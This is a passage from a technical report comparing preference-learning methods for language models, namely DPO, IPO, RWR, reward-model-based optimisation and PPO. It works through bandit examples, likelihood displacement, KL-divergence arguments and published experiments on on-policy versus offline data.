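In this bandit, switching IPO from offline to on-policy data added 0.10 to the reward, while replacing on-policy RWR with on-policy IPO added 0.04. On-policy RWR also beat offline IPO, even though RWR lacks IPO's negative gradient.

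The effect of the data is harder to interpret than the effect of the loss. According to the appendix, an online run draws ten responses to each of ten prompts and repeats this 100 times, which gives 10,000 responses with true rewards. An offline dataset with ten responses to each of the 100 possible prompts has only 1,000. Online IPO had both newer samples and far more information about the reward, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

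The small gap between RWR and IPO on on-policy data fits the earlier result that a baseline affects only the noise when the samples come from the current policy. RWR's weights are all positive, but with such samples its update is on average the same as one that lowers the probability of below-average responses. With offline data the two updates differ even on average, so a negative gradient can matter more. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that the negative gradient helps because it may make the learning signal less noisy, but they leave the proof to later work.

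### When both responses become less likely

DPO and IPO train the policy to widen the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities, but neither loss requires the winner to become more likely. For example, if the winner's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the loser's from 0.10 to 0.01, the winner becomes five times as likely as the loser, and the other responses gain a total of 0.14 in probability.

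Tajwar and colleagues trained with IPO in the bandit, varying the number of prompts. With few prompts, winning responses became more likely and losing responses less likely. As the number of prompts grew, both became less likely, and the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset.

The winner's probability can fall because responses in this bandit share parameters, so a step that makes the loser less likely can also make a similar winner less likely. If every response had its own adjustable score, training on a single pair could only raise the winner's probability, because each step would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged.

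A fall in the likelihoods of both winning and losing responses is not necessarily a bad sign here. Under R₁, the winning responses consist mostly of tokens with zero reward. A policy with a reward of 0.82 has moved most of its probability to tokens near 70, so it has very probably lowered the likelihood of those winning responses too.

In language models, the results varied between experiments. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B with DPO on AlpacaFarm, winning and losing responses both became less likely. When they trained the larger Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from several models, winning responses became more likely and losing ones less likely. They attribute the difference to UltraFeedback's pairs, which often contain one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5 and so differ more in content. But the two experiments also used different models, so comparing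 them can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the model.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the winner's likelihood "likelihood displacement" and show that it can happen even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. They trained three language models this way with DPO. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs that each used a different prompt. "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

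In their explanation, a language model turns the text so far into a vector h and scores each possible next token z by the inner product of h and the token's vector W_z. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_winner − W_loser, which changes every other token's score in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that direction.

A simplified example with one-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can gain. Suppose that "Never" is at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h by −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. The score of "Never" changes by −0.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but both have fallen and "Yes" has risen. (Training also changes the token vectors, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.)

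For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures how similar the two responses in a pair are, using the vectors the model computes while processing them. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs grouped by score. The winners' likelihood rose in the groups with low scores and fell in those with high scores, with larger falls at higher scores. The number of characters or words by which two responses differ did not predict the fall. These results support the suggestion that pairs of similar responses cause the fall, and they show that one dataset can contain both harmful and harmless pairs. Their analysis also shows how adding training pairs can make the fall worse, which fits the bandit result.

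In the most worrying example, Razin and colleagues trained a model to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two responses to each request, and a judge model ranked refusals higher. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop, as did training on responses from a varied set of other models.

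Razin and colleagues call their pairs on-policy because the model generated them, but it did so only once, before training. In this report's terms, they are offline data from the reference policy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy keeps generating new pairs. It does suggest that two responses sampled from the same model may be too similar.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives another explanation, based on how unlikely the losing response already is. It describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response concentrates probability on the responses that were already most likely. In the three-arm example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A gradient step that only lowers the log-probability of C lowers C's score and raises A's by 0.70 and B's by 0.25, times the learning rate. A gains the most because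 it is already the most likely, even though it is the worst response.

Offline training repeatedly pushes down the same losing responses, so they become less and less likely and the effect grows. On-policy data has an advantage because a policy rarely samples a response that is already extremely unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces a similar shift of probability in ordinary multiclass logistic regression, so the problem is not specific to language models. It addresses the problem by weakening the negative gradient on losing responses that are already very unlikely.

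Researchers still disagree about the best remedy for displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue and suggests that similar pairs may still carry useful information, even if losses like DPO's handle them badly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the total probability of each pair roughly constant, which would limit unwanted shifts to other responses. The penalty would probably hurt in the R₁ bandit, though, because the best responses are missing from the data and can gain probability only if other responses lose it.

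### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues propose a single explanation, based on the asymmetry of KL divergence, for why on-policy sampling and negative gradients both help. Let p be the current policy and q the optimal one. The forward KL, KL(q ‖ p), is large when p gives little probability to responses that are common under q, so minimising it tends to spread probability over all of them. They call such an objective mode-covering. The reverse KL, KL(p ‖ q), is large when responses that are common under p are rare under q. It can be fairly small even if p covers only some of the good responses, and they call such an objective mode-seeking.

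Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL. Putting DPO's formula for the reward into the penalised objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximising J means minimising the reverse KL. Offline imitation instead minimises a forward KL whose target is the reference policy reweighted by the method's own weights. For best-of-N, this target is the distribution of the best of N reference responses, which generally differs from π_opt.

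Tajwar and colleagues also place on-policy RWR in the mode-seeking group. Their proof assumes that RWR maximises the penalised objective, which is doubtful. When every sample comes from the current policy, an RWR step increases the average of exp(r/β), which includes no penalty for divergence from the reference.

Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that offline DPO and IPO do not minimise the reverse KL. They prove that, for these losses, there is always some choice of pairs for which a negative gradient widens the gap between winner and loser at least as fast as imitation alone. The winner also becomes more likely than it would under imitation if the gradients for the winner and loser don't, on average, point in similar directions. Pairs of similar responses tend to break that condition, which is consistent with the findings on displacement.

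To compare the two divergences, Tajwar and colleagues give each response its own score and take one gradient step with learning rate η. Their Lemma 6.4 gives the change in each response's log-probability, up to a constant that is the same for all responses:

Forward KL: η (q(y) − p(y))

Reverse KL: η p(y) [log(q(y) / p(y)) + KL(p ‖ q)]

In the forward formula, a response moves according to the difference between its target and current probabilities. The reverse formula includes a logarithm that can be very large for a rare response with a high target, but the whole expression is multiplied by the response's current probability, p(y). A response that the policy hardly ever gives therefore moves slowly, even if its target is high.

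Suppose that the policy mostly chooses a bad arm and rarely chooses the good one, with p = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and q = (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). KL(p ‖ q) is then about 1.59. With η = 1, the formulas give:

| Arm | Current p | Target q | Forward step | Reverse step | p after forward step | p after reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.39 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
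| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | +0.75 | +0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The reverse KL raises arm 3, the good arm, more slowly than the forward KL does. It also raises arm 2's score, although arm 2 is already above its target. Arm 3's probability passes one half after three steps with the forward KL and after five with the reverse KL. If arm 3 started at 0.001 and arm 2 at 0.199, the first forward step would raise arm 3's score more than 90 times as much as the first reverse step.

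This seems to contradict the claim that mode-seeking objectives move probability faster. Tajwar and colleagues prove that claim only for certain pairs of arms, in the three cases of their Theorem 6.5, and this example falls outside all of them:

- Case 1 requires two arms with equal current probabilities and different targets. No two arms here have equal probabilities. Even when they do, the probability must be high enough. For targets of 0.80 and 0.10, the reverse KL separates the arms faster only if both currently have more than about 0.34.
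- Case 2 requires two arms with equal targets well above their current probabilities. Arms 1 and 2 have equal targets, but both are already above them.
- Case 3 requires two arms with equal targets far below their current probabilities, and says that the reverse KL pushes the more common arm down harder relative to the other. Arms 1 and 2 come close to meeting this condition, but the target is 0.67 times arm 2's current probability, which is not small enough. Relative to arm 2, arm 1 falls by 0.65 under the forward KL and by only 0.57 under the reverse KL. For the conclusion to hold at these current probabilities, both targets would have to be below about 0.011.

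None of the theorem's cases compares the common bad arm with the rare good one, the comparison that matters most under R₁, so the theorem can't explain why negative gradients helped most there. The ceiling on offline imitation is a better explanation, and it has little to do with the direction of the KL divergence. The forward formula also assumes that the learner knows q exactly, but an offline dataset may not contain the best response.

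Both divergences lead to q if training continues long enough, so the theory concerns only how a policy reaches q. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two are equivalent in this way only if the model has enough capacity and training reaches the true optimum. These conditions rarely hold when a small language model learns to imitate a large one, so the choice of divergence can also affect the final result.

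Committing early to a few good responses can also be a weakness. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself drives a policy towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the reward part of the update, this cancels the factor p(y) that slows learning on rare responses.

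### Length tasks and chat data

Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO in language models with Pref-FT, which imitates the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. DPO did much better than Pref-FT and offline RWR on Min Length and Skew Length, where short responses are better but rare under the reference policy. All the methods performed similarly on Mode Length, where good responses are already common. In the bandit experiments, a negative gradient also helped more when good responses were rare.

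On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO also improved on the reference policy more than Pref-FT did, as judged by a separate reward model. Pref-FT trained only on winners, but it made losers more likely too, and the gap between them hardly grew. Imitating a good response evidently also makes similar, worse responses more likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) studied the two halves of the DPO loss separately. The half that raises winners contributed most to moving the model towards responses like those in its training data, while the half that lowers losers affected its behaviour on other kinds of data later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, which would fit the extrapolation in the bandit.

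For on-policy DPO, Tajwar and colleagues sampled several responses from the current policy, ranked them with the same kind of fitted reward model as in the staleness experiments, and trained on the resulting comparisons. The table gives the average response length at convergence, where shorter is better. The numbers in brackets appear to show the spread across runs.

| Method | Min Length | Hours | Skew Length | Hours |
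|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.3 | 11.8 (14.0) | 0.12 |
| On-policy PPO | 20.5 (25.4) | 4.84 | 15.8 (11.1) | 7.26 |
| On-policy RWR | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.5 | 15.8 (9.3) | 15.5 |
| On-policy DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.4 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.4 |

On Min Length, on-policy data made DPO about three times as fast but did not improve its final result. On Skew Length, offline DPO stopped improving early, while on-policy DPO reached the shortest possible response. The spread for offline DPO is larger than its average, so some runs probably did much better than others. Offline DPO did at least as well as on-policy RWR on both tasks, whereas in the bandit on-policy RWR beat offline IPO. The relative importance of the data and the loss therefore differed from the bandit, but combining on-policy data with a negative gradient gave the best or joint-best result in both settings. Tajwar and colleagues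 did not test on-policy DPO on AlpacaFarm or UltraFeedback.

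## More samples without more labels: the linear and neural bandits of Li, Xu and Yu

On-policy DPO beat offline DPO on Skew Length without any extra preference labels, which is puzzling. Processing data can lose information about its source but never add any (the data-processing inequality), so the scores of a reward model fitted to old comparisons can't contain more information about preferences than the comparisons themselves. Offline DPO trains directly on those comparisons, so one might expect it to do at least as well.

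Solving the puzzle requires a bandit in which the number of samples grows but the set of labels stays fixed. The hundred-token bandit doesn't meet this requirement, because its new samples come with true rewards. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) presents two bandits that do.

### Three ways to use the same comparisons

Li and colleagues compare DPO with two methods that first fit a Bradley–Terry reward model r̂ to the labelled pairs. Reward-model-based policy optimisation (RMB-PO) then maximises the usual KL-penalised objective on the policy's own responses to the prompts in those pairs, with r̂ in place of the true reward. RMB-PO+ does the same with a larger set of new, unlabelled prompts. Unlabelled prompts are cheap, and Li and colleagues note that the developers of the language model Llama 2 used them this way.

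| Method | Prompts used to train the policy | Responses | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The labelled ones | The two in each pair | The original ones |
| RMB-PO | The labelled ones | The policy's own | The original ones, through r̂ |
| RMB-PO+ | New, unlabelled ones | The policy's own | The original ones, through r̂ |

Li, Xu and Yu attribute the differences to three sources of error. The goal is a high average reward over all prompts and all the responses the policy might give, but each method only approximates that average. The first error is the difference between the reward model r̂ and the true reward, which more samples can't reduce. The second comes from using only a few responses to estimate the average over responses. RMB-PO reduces this error because the reward model can score responses that no rater compared. The third comes from using a small set of prompts to estimate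 the average over prompts, and RMB-PO+ reduces it by adding prompts.

These bandits have few enough responses that the experimenters can compute the policy's average score exactly, without sampling. Every update therefore uses the current policy's true distribution and is unaffected by stale samples.

### A linear bandit with four responses

In the first bandit, a prompt is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are four possible responses, a = 0, 1, 2 or 3. The reward is

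r(s, a) = (a + 1) · cos(πs) + 2 · sin(πs) / (a + 1),

where π is the number 3.14, not a policy. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, (a + 1)cos(πs) and sin(πs)/(a + 1), with weights 1 and 2. The reward model is given the features and has to estimate only the weights.

Response 3 is best when s is below about 0.35, and response 0 is best otherwise. A policy that follows this rule earns 1.86 on average. Always giving response 0 earns 1.27, and choosing at random earns 0.66.

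Li and colleagues used 20 labelled pairs and 200 unlabelled prompts. A uniformly random policy supplied the pairs and served as the reference policy. They set β to 0.01 and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The reward model ranked only 60 to 80 per cent of its training pairs correctly. A rough reward model can still be useful here because the best response depends only on the ratio of the two weights. If the model gave both features equal weight, the switch from response 3 to response 0 would occur at 0.42 instead of 0.35, and the average reward would fall by only about 0.03.

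The policy also computes a weighted sum of two features for each response, then turns the sums into probabilities. In one version, the policy uses the same features as the reward. In the other, the sine and cosine are swapped, so the policy's features no longer suit the task. The second bandit uses neural networks instead of linear functions.

Li and colleagues measured the optimality gap, the difference between the best possible average reward and the policy's average reward. DPO did poorly and RMB-PO+ did best. They consider their main result to be that extra prompts helped even when the policy had the same features as the reward. In the notes to their code, they describe optimising the policy on extra prompts as the key to using the reward model's ability to generalise.

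### What the extra prompts can and cannot explain

The main result is harder to explain than it looks, because DPO and training against a reward model should give the same policy when both use the same features and the reference policy is uniform. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the features of the two responses in a pair. A reward model with weights ω predicts a reward gap of ω · (φ₁ − φ₂), and DPO gives a policy with weights θ an implied reward gap of βθ · (φ₁ − φ₂). Both gaps go into the same logistic loss, so if the best weights for the reward model are ω̂, the best weights for DPO are ω̂/β. The policy that maximises the learned reward r̂ minus the KL penalty also has weights ω̂/β, whichever prompts it trains on.

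All three methods therefore have the same optimum, and neither the second nor the third error can cause a difference between them there. Any gap must come from training that stops before the optimum. This is plausible because β is so small that true reward weights of 1 and 2 correspond to policy weights of 100 and 200. Li and colleagues optimised the policy with a step size of 0.1, using AdaGrad, which shrinks its steps over time. A weight would need at least 2,000 steps to reach 200, and probably far more. Extra prompts may help a partly trained policy find the right ratio of weights sooner, but that would be an advantage in optimisation, not in estimating an average.

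Their explanation works better when the features differ. With sine and cosine exchanged, the policy can't switch directly from response 3 to response 0 as s increases. It has to pass through responses 2 and 1, which are never the best. Even the best deterministic rule of this kind falls about 0.08 short of the optimum. The policy has to give up reward on some prompts to do better on others, and which trade-off is worthwhile can be learned more reliably from 200 prompts than from 20.

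DPO is also at a disadvantage here because its loss depends on how well the policy predicts every comparison, including those between two responses that a good policy would never give. A rough calculation, with a squared loss in place of the logistic one, suggests that DPO would end up about 0.15 short of the optimum even with unlimited pairs. RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ optimize only the reward of the responses the policy gives, not how well it ranks poor ones, so they can do better than DPO without any new information about preferences.

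Li and colleagues compare this with imitation learning, where a system learns from an expert's behaviour. Copying the expert's actions works only in situations like those in the expert's data. Adversarial imitation learning also trains on situations the learner reaches through its own actions, which can give better results according to earlier theoretical work.

### Bounds for rewards and policies of different sizes

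If the policy and the reward model have different features, one may also have more of them. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, worked out how this affects the number of comparisons that each method needs. They give no experiments, but their setting resembles the linear bandit. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, the policy has d_P features, and there are n labelled pairs. They assume at first that both methods find the exact optimum of their losses. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the pairs cover the features, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

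RLHF: β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R / n)

DPO: β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) + d_P / (βn)

where π_best is the policy with the highest reward. The first term is the cost of the KL penalty. RLHF can remove it by setting β to zero once it has a reward model. DPO can't, because its second term would grow without limit. The best compromise for DPO is a β of about √(d_P / n), which makes the second term √(d_P / n).

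The comparison then depends on the number of features. With 10,000 pairs, 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, the second term is about 0.03 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO. DPO would need 100 times as many pairs to match RLHF.

Nika and colleagues also compare the methods when d_R and d_P are equal. They conclude that RLHF does better with few pairs and DPO with many, because DPO's 1/n bound eventually falls below RLHF's 1/√n bound. This conclusion is doubtful if the features are also the same. With the same β, both methods then produce the same policy, as explained above, so the gap between the bounds can't reflect a difference in performance.

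Their results on gradient descent are also relevant to the linear bandit. Each step multiplies the bound on the reward model's error by 1 − 1/n and the bound on DPO's error by 1 − β/n. With 20 pairs and a β of 0.01, the first bound halves in about 14 steps and the second in about 1,400. Li and colleagues used different optimisers, so these numbers don't apply directly to their experiment, but the results make it more likely that slow training caused some of DPO's gap.

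The advantage shifts to DPO when the true reward lies outside the reward model's class. If the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to ε, RLHF has an additional error of up to 2ε that more data cannot remove. In the bounds, DPO's additional error is never larger than this, and a smaller β can reduce it as n grows. This requires a policy class that still contains a suitable policy. In the second version of the linear bandit, the reward model instead has the right features and the policy has the wrong ones.

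Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, extend the comparison to online DPO. They find that RLHF, offline DPO or online DPO can each come out ahead, depending on which class is wrong, the reward class or the policy class. Online DPO can beat both of the others when the two classes match but neither contains the right answer. They also construct a sparse-reward case in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to recover a useful reward model. Which method works better for language models therefore depends on whether their rewards really are simpler than their policies.

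### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that they often are. They begin by proving a general version of the equivalence found in the linear bandit. If the policy class and the reward-model class can express the same reward functions, and training is exact, RLHF and DPO give the same policy. This holds for any number of pairs and however poorly they cover the possible responses. (With a reference policy, the proof also requires the best policies to be in the class.)

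Language models come close to meeting the condition on the classes, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace the final layer with one that produces a single score. But Swamy and colleagues point out that the function a network has to learn can be simple even if the network is large. They give the example of a maze, where judging a finished path only requires checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while producing a path requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap.

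Neural networks often need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If so, the reward model can find a simple function that explains the comparisons, and the reinforcement-learning stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for such functions. DPO searches among all policies, including many that no simple reward would produce, and needs more data to rule them out. On this account, the new samples help compute the policy that follows from a simple reward, but they add no information about preferences.

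DPO does have a reward model of its own, the one implied by the policy, but that model is no simpler than the policy. Its score for a response is a sum of terms for the individual tokens, and each term has to take account of everything that might follow. Leaving out the reference policy and setting β to 1, the optimal policy's score for a token is

Q(text so far, token) = log of the sum of exp(r(response)) over all responses that continue from that token.

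Suppose a response has two tokens. If the first token is A, both continuations earn 0; if it is B, one earns 2 and the other −5. The scores are log 2 ≈ 0.69 for A and log(e² + e⁻⁵) ≈ 2.00 for B, so the policy should start with B about 79 per cent of the time. A separate reward model only has to score the four finished responses, whereas the policy has to learn that B is a good start even though one of its two continuations earns −5. With responses of 50 tokens, the sum runs over a huge number of continuations.

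When a response is a single token, Q equals the reward because there are no later tokens to sum over. The argument therefore predicts no advantage for RLHF in an ordinary bandit, where the policy follows directly from the reward. It can't explain the results of Li and colleagues or be tested with their bandits. The hundred-token bandit has longer responses, but each token adds to the reward independently, so choosing a token doesn't require looking ahead.

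### Tests on summaries of Reddit posts

Swamy and colleagues tested the argument by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so that the loss couldn't explain a difference in results. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The reward model was trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO and started from the same fine-tuned model.

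The table's results come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They are the percentages of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones, over three training runs.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2 | not given |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
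| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO did better by about six points with the same number of gradient steps. These runs used a single batch of samples, which the starting policy generated before online training began. In the fourth row that policy is also the reference policy, so the data is offline in the usual sense. The gain there could come from using the model's own summaries or from choosing the best and worst of 25, but it can't come from keeping samples up to date.

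Swamy and colleagues then considered other explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online methods stay closer to the reference policy | Same regulariser for both | Online DPO still won |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | All pairs written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy |
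| Reward models generalise better to new responses | Separate reward models compared with those implied by policies | Separate models were better, but on familiar responses too |

The result for extra prompts seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that unlabelled prompts help. The results probably differ because the experiments started with different numbers of prompts. The linear bandit had 20 labelled prompts, whereas the summarisation dataset has about 93,000 training examples, so the error from having too few prompts was probably already small for summarisation. Li and colleagues also mention earlier work in which training on unlabelled prompts improved a language model, so the benefit isn't confined to bandits.

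In the test with GPT-4o labels, online DPO from the fine-tuned model did only about as well as offline DPO when the offline pairs came from that same model. The reward model was scoring the same kind of responses that GPT-4o had already labelled, so it could add little. This suggests that much of the six-point gap came from the source of the responses. The later gain, from new samples of the offline DPO policy, is better evidence that a reward model can get more out of the same labels.

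In the last test, separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models that had to add up token scores, and adding DPO's reference policy lowered accuracy further. The more accurate models also chose better summaries in best-of-N sampling, as N grew. Swamy and colleagues don't regard better generalisation as the full reason, because it doesn't explain why the separate models are more accurate. They argue that the separate models have a simpler function to learn.

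They found some direct support for the claim that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

### Removing the generation-verification gap

If the argument is right, online DPO should also lose its advantage when generation is no harder than verification. In the first of two tests of this by Swamy and colleagues, the models wrote summaries of at most two words, which makes the task almost a bandit problem. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the original pairs. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.

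In the second test, they kept the summaries long but made the reward complicated by using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online DPO brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not yet reached its limit.

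Both results match the prediction, but each has a simpler possible explanation. The summaries were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely words nearly every time. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post would probably include many duplicates, leaving the reward model little to choose between. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to score summaries without seeing the reference, so its rankings may have been poor. An inaccurate reward model would remove the benefit of online training whether or not verification is generally easier than generation.

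If Swamy and colleagues are right, the gap should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, because DPO should then be able to learn the right policy directly. They trained on different fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that the full dataset is still much too small for this task. That is possible, but it means that the experiment couldn't have counted against their argument.

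*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) more directly disputes the claim that the reward models implied by policies struggle because they have to generate as well as verify. It confirms that they often generalise worse than separate reward models, even with the same data, loss and underlying language model, but argues that a policy may be able to recognise a good answer without being able to write one. The paper instead traces the difference to a greater reliance on the particular tokens in a response, which makes implied reward models less reliable when the wording changes. If this is right, a separate reward model can still make better use of old labels than DPO does because of how it computes the score, and verification need not be easier than generation.

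## Responses missing from the offline data: DPO and PPO in small bandits

Reward models and DPO policies both have to generalise to responses that no rater has compared. The DPO loss does not directly limit the probability of a response that appears in none of the labelled pairs. PPO samples from the policy during training, so it can penalise such a response as soon as the policy starts to produce it. A bandit with three arms is enough to show this difference.

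### Three arms and one comparison

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, consider a bandit with three arms and no prompts. The reference policy chooses arms 1 and 2 half the time each and never chooses arm 3. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which arm 1 beat arm 2. The reference policy gives these two arms equal probability, so it cancels out of the DPO loss, which becomes

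L_DPO = log(1 + (π(2) / π(1))^β).

The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of arms 1 and 2. It approaches zero, its lowest possible value, as arm 2 becomes rare relative to arm 1. A policy that chooses arm 1 10 per cent of the time and arm 3 the other 90 per cent therefore minimises the loss just as well as a policy that always chooses arm 1.

A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so suppose instead that the reference policy chooses arm 3 with probability 0.001. The table compares two trained policies at β = 0.5.

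| Policy | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | DPO loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mostly arm 1 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Mostly arm 3 | 0.0998 | 0.0001 | 0.9001 | 0.03 | 2.98 |

The two trained policies have the same DPO loss, but their KL penalties differ by 2.64. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reward for arm 3 could offset that difference.

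In the DPO loss, β only scales the log-ratios of responses in the dataset. PPO computes the penalty from responses that the policy generates. If the policy chooses arm 3 nine times in ten, each of those samples carries a penalty of β log(0.9/0.001), about 3.4. DPO never samples arm 3, so it never computes this term.

Xu, Fu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible also minimises the DPO loss. They use the three arms to show that the reverse doesn't hold, but this counterexample works only if arm 3 has a reference probability of exactly zero. If every response has a nonzero reference probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the optimum for its own implied reward, which also fits the comparisons as well as possible. PPO could then reach the same bad policy if the reward model happened to learn that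 reward.

The reward model has no data on arm 3 either, and may overrate it. If it gives arms 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the policy that maximises the penalised objective chooses arm 3 1.3 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and 98 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. The KL penalty protects against errors in the reward model only if they are small enough relative to β.

DPO training doesn't necessarily lead to arm 3, even though the loss permits it. If each arm has its own adjustable score, plain gradient descent from the reference policy in the table can only make arm 3 less likely. Arm 3 can become more likely if the arms share parameters, as a language model's responses do.

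### Eight prompts and eight responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks in a bandit with eight prompts and eight responses. They made response 1 the best answer to prompt 1, response 2 the best answer to prompt 2, and so on. They created a random preference dataset that was consistent with this rule but covered only some of the pairs for each prompt. The policy and the reward model were separate networks that took in the prompt and gave a value for each response.

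DPO made some responses more likely than they were under the reference policy, even though the data didn't cover them. In one case the probability rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO gave them low probabilities and learned the best answers. A likely reason for DPO's mistakes is that each network shares parameters across prompts, so a response that wins comparisons under one prompt may also gain probability under another, where the data has no comparisons for it.

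Xu, Fu and colleagues attribute PPO's success to the KL penalty, but the penalty can't be the only reason. The reference policy gave that response a probability of 0.11, close to the one in eight that a uniform policy would give, so the penalty for moving towards it would have been about as large as for any other response. PPO must also have benefited from a reward model that still scored the best answers above the overrated ones. The experiment illustrates the problem with one small example and doesn't show how often it occurs across datasets.

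They then looked for the same weakness in Llama-2-7B, using SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs with labels for helpfulness and safety. They had fine-tuned their reference policy on a different dataset, Alpaca, so its responses were probably rather different from those in the pairs.

| Training | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 41.6 |
| DPO | 55.4 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning the reference policy on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8 |
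| The same, without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 80.8 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8 |
| PPO from the original reference policy | 99.5 |

DPO improved when the reference policy became more like the data, which is consistent with the bandit result. But fine-tuning on safe responses also directly teaches a model to be safe, so better coverage may explain only part of the 16-point gain. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe also made the model much less helpful. When the researchers instead generated new pairs from the fine-tuned model and labelled them with a reward model, DPO reached 86.7 per cent after one round and 99.7 per cent after two, though it remained less helpful than PPO.

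Xu, Fu and colleagues used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. After one pass through the data, the model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code. PPO solved 22.4 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent before preference training. The DPO result looks like a policy moving its probability to responses outside the data. But PPO had the advantage of new information as well as new samples, because its reward came from running each new program on test cases.

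### Deterministic preferences and IPO

The three-arm example also shows the weakness in DPO that IPO is meant to fix, because arm 1 wins every comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues studied this problem with two arms, a uniform reference policy and no missing responses. If arm 1 always wins, DPO converges to a policy that always chooses it, whatever β is. IPO instead gives arm 1 a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

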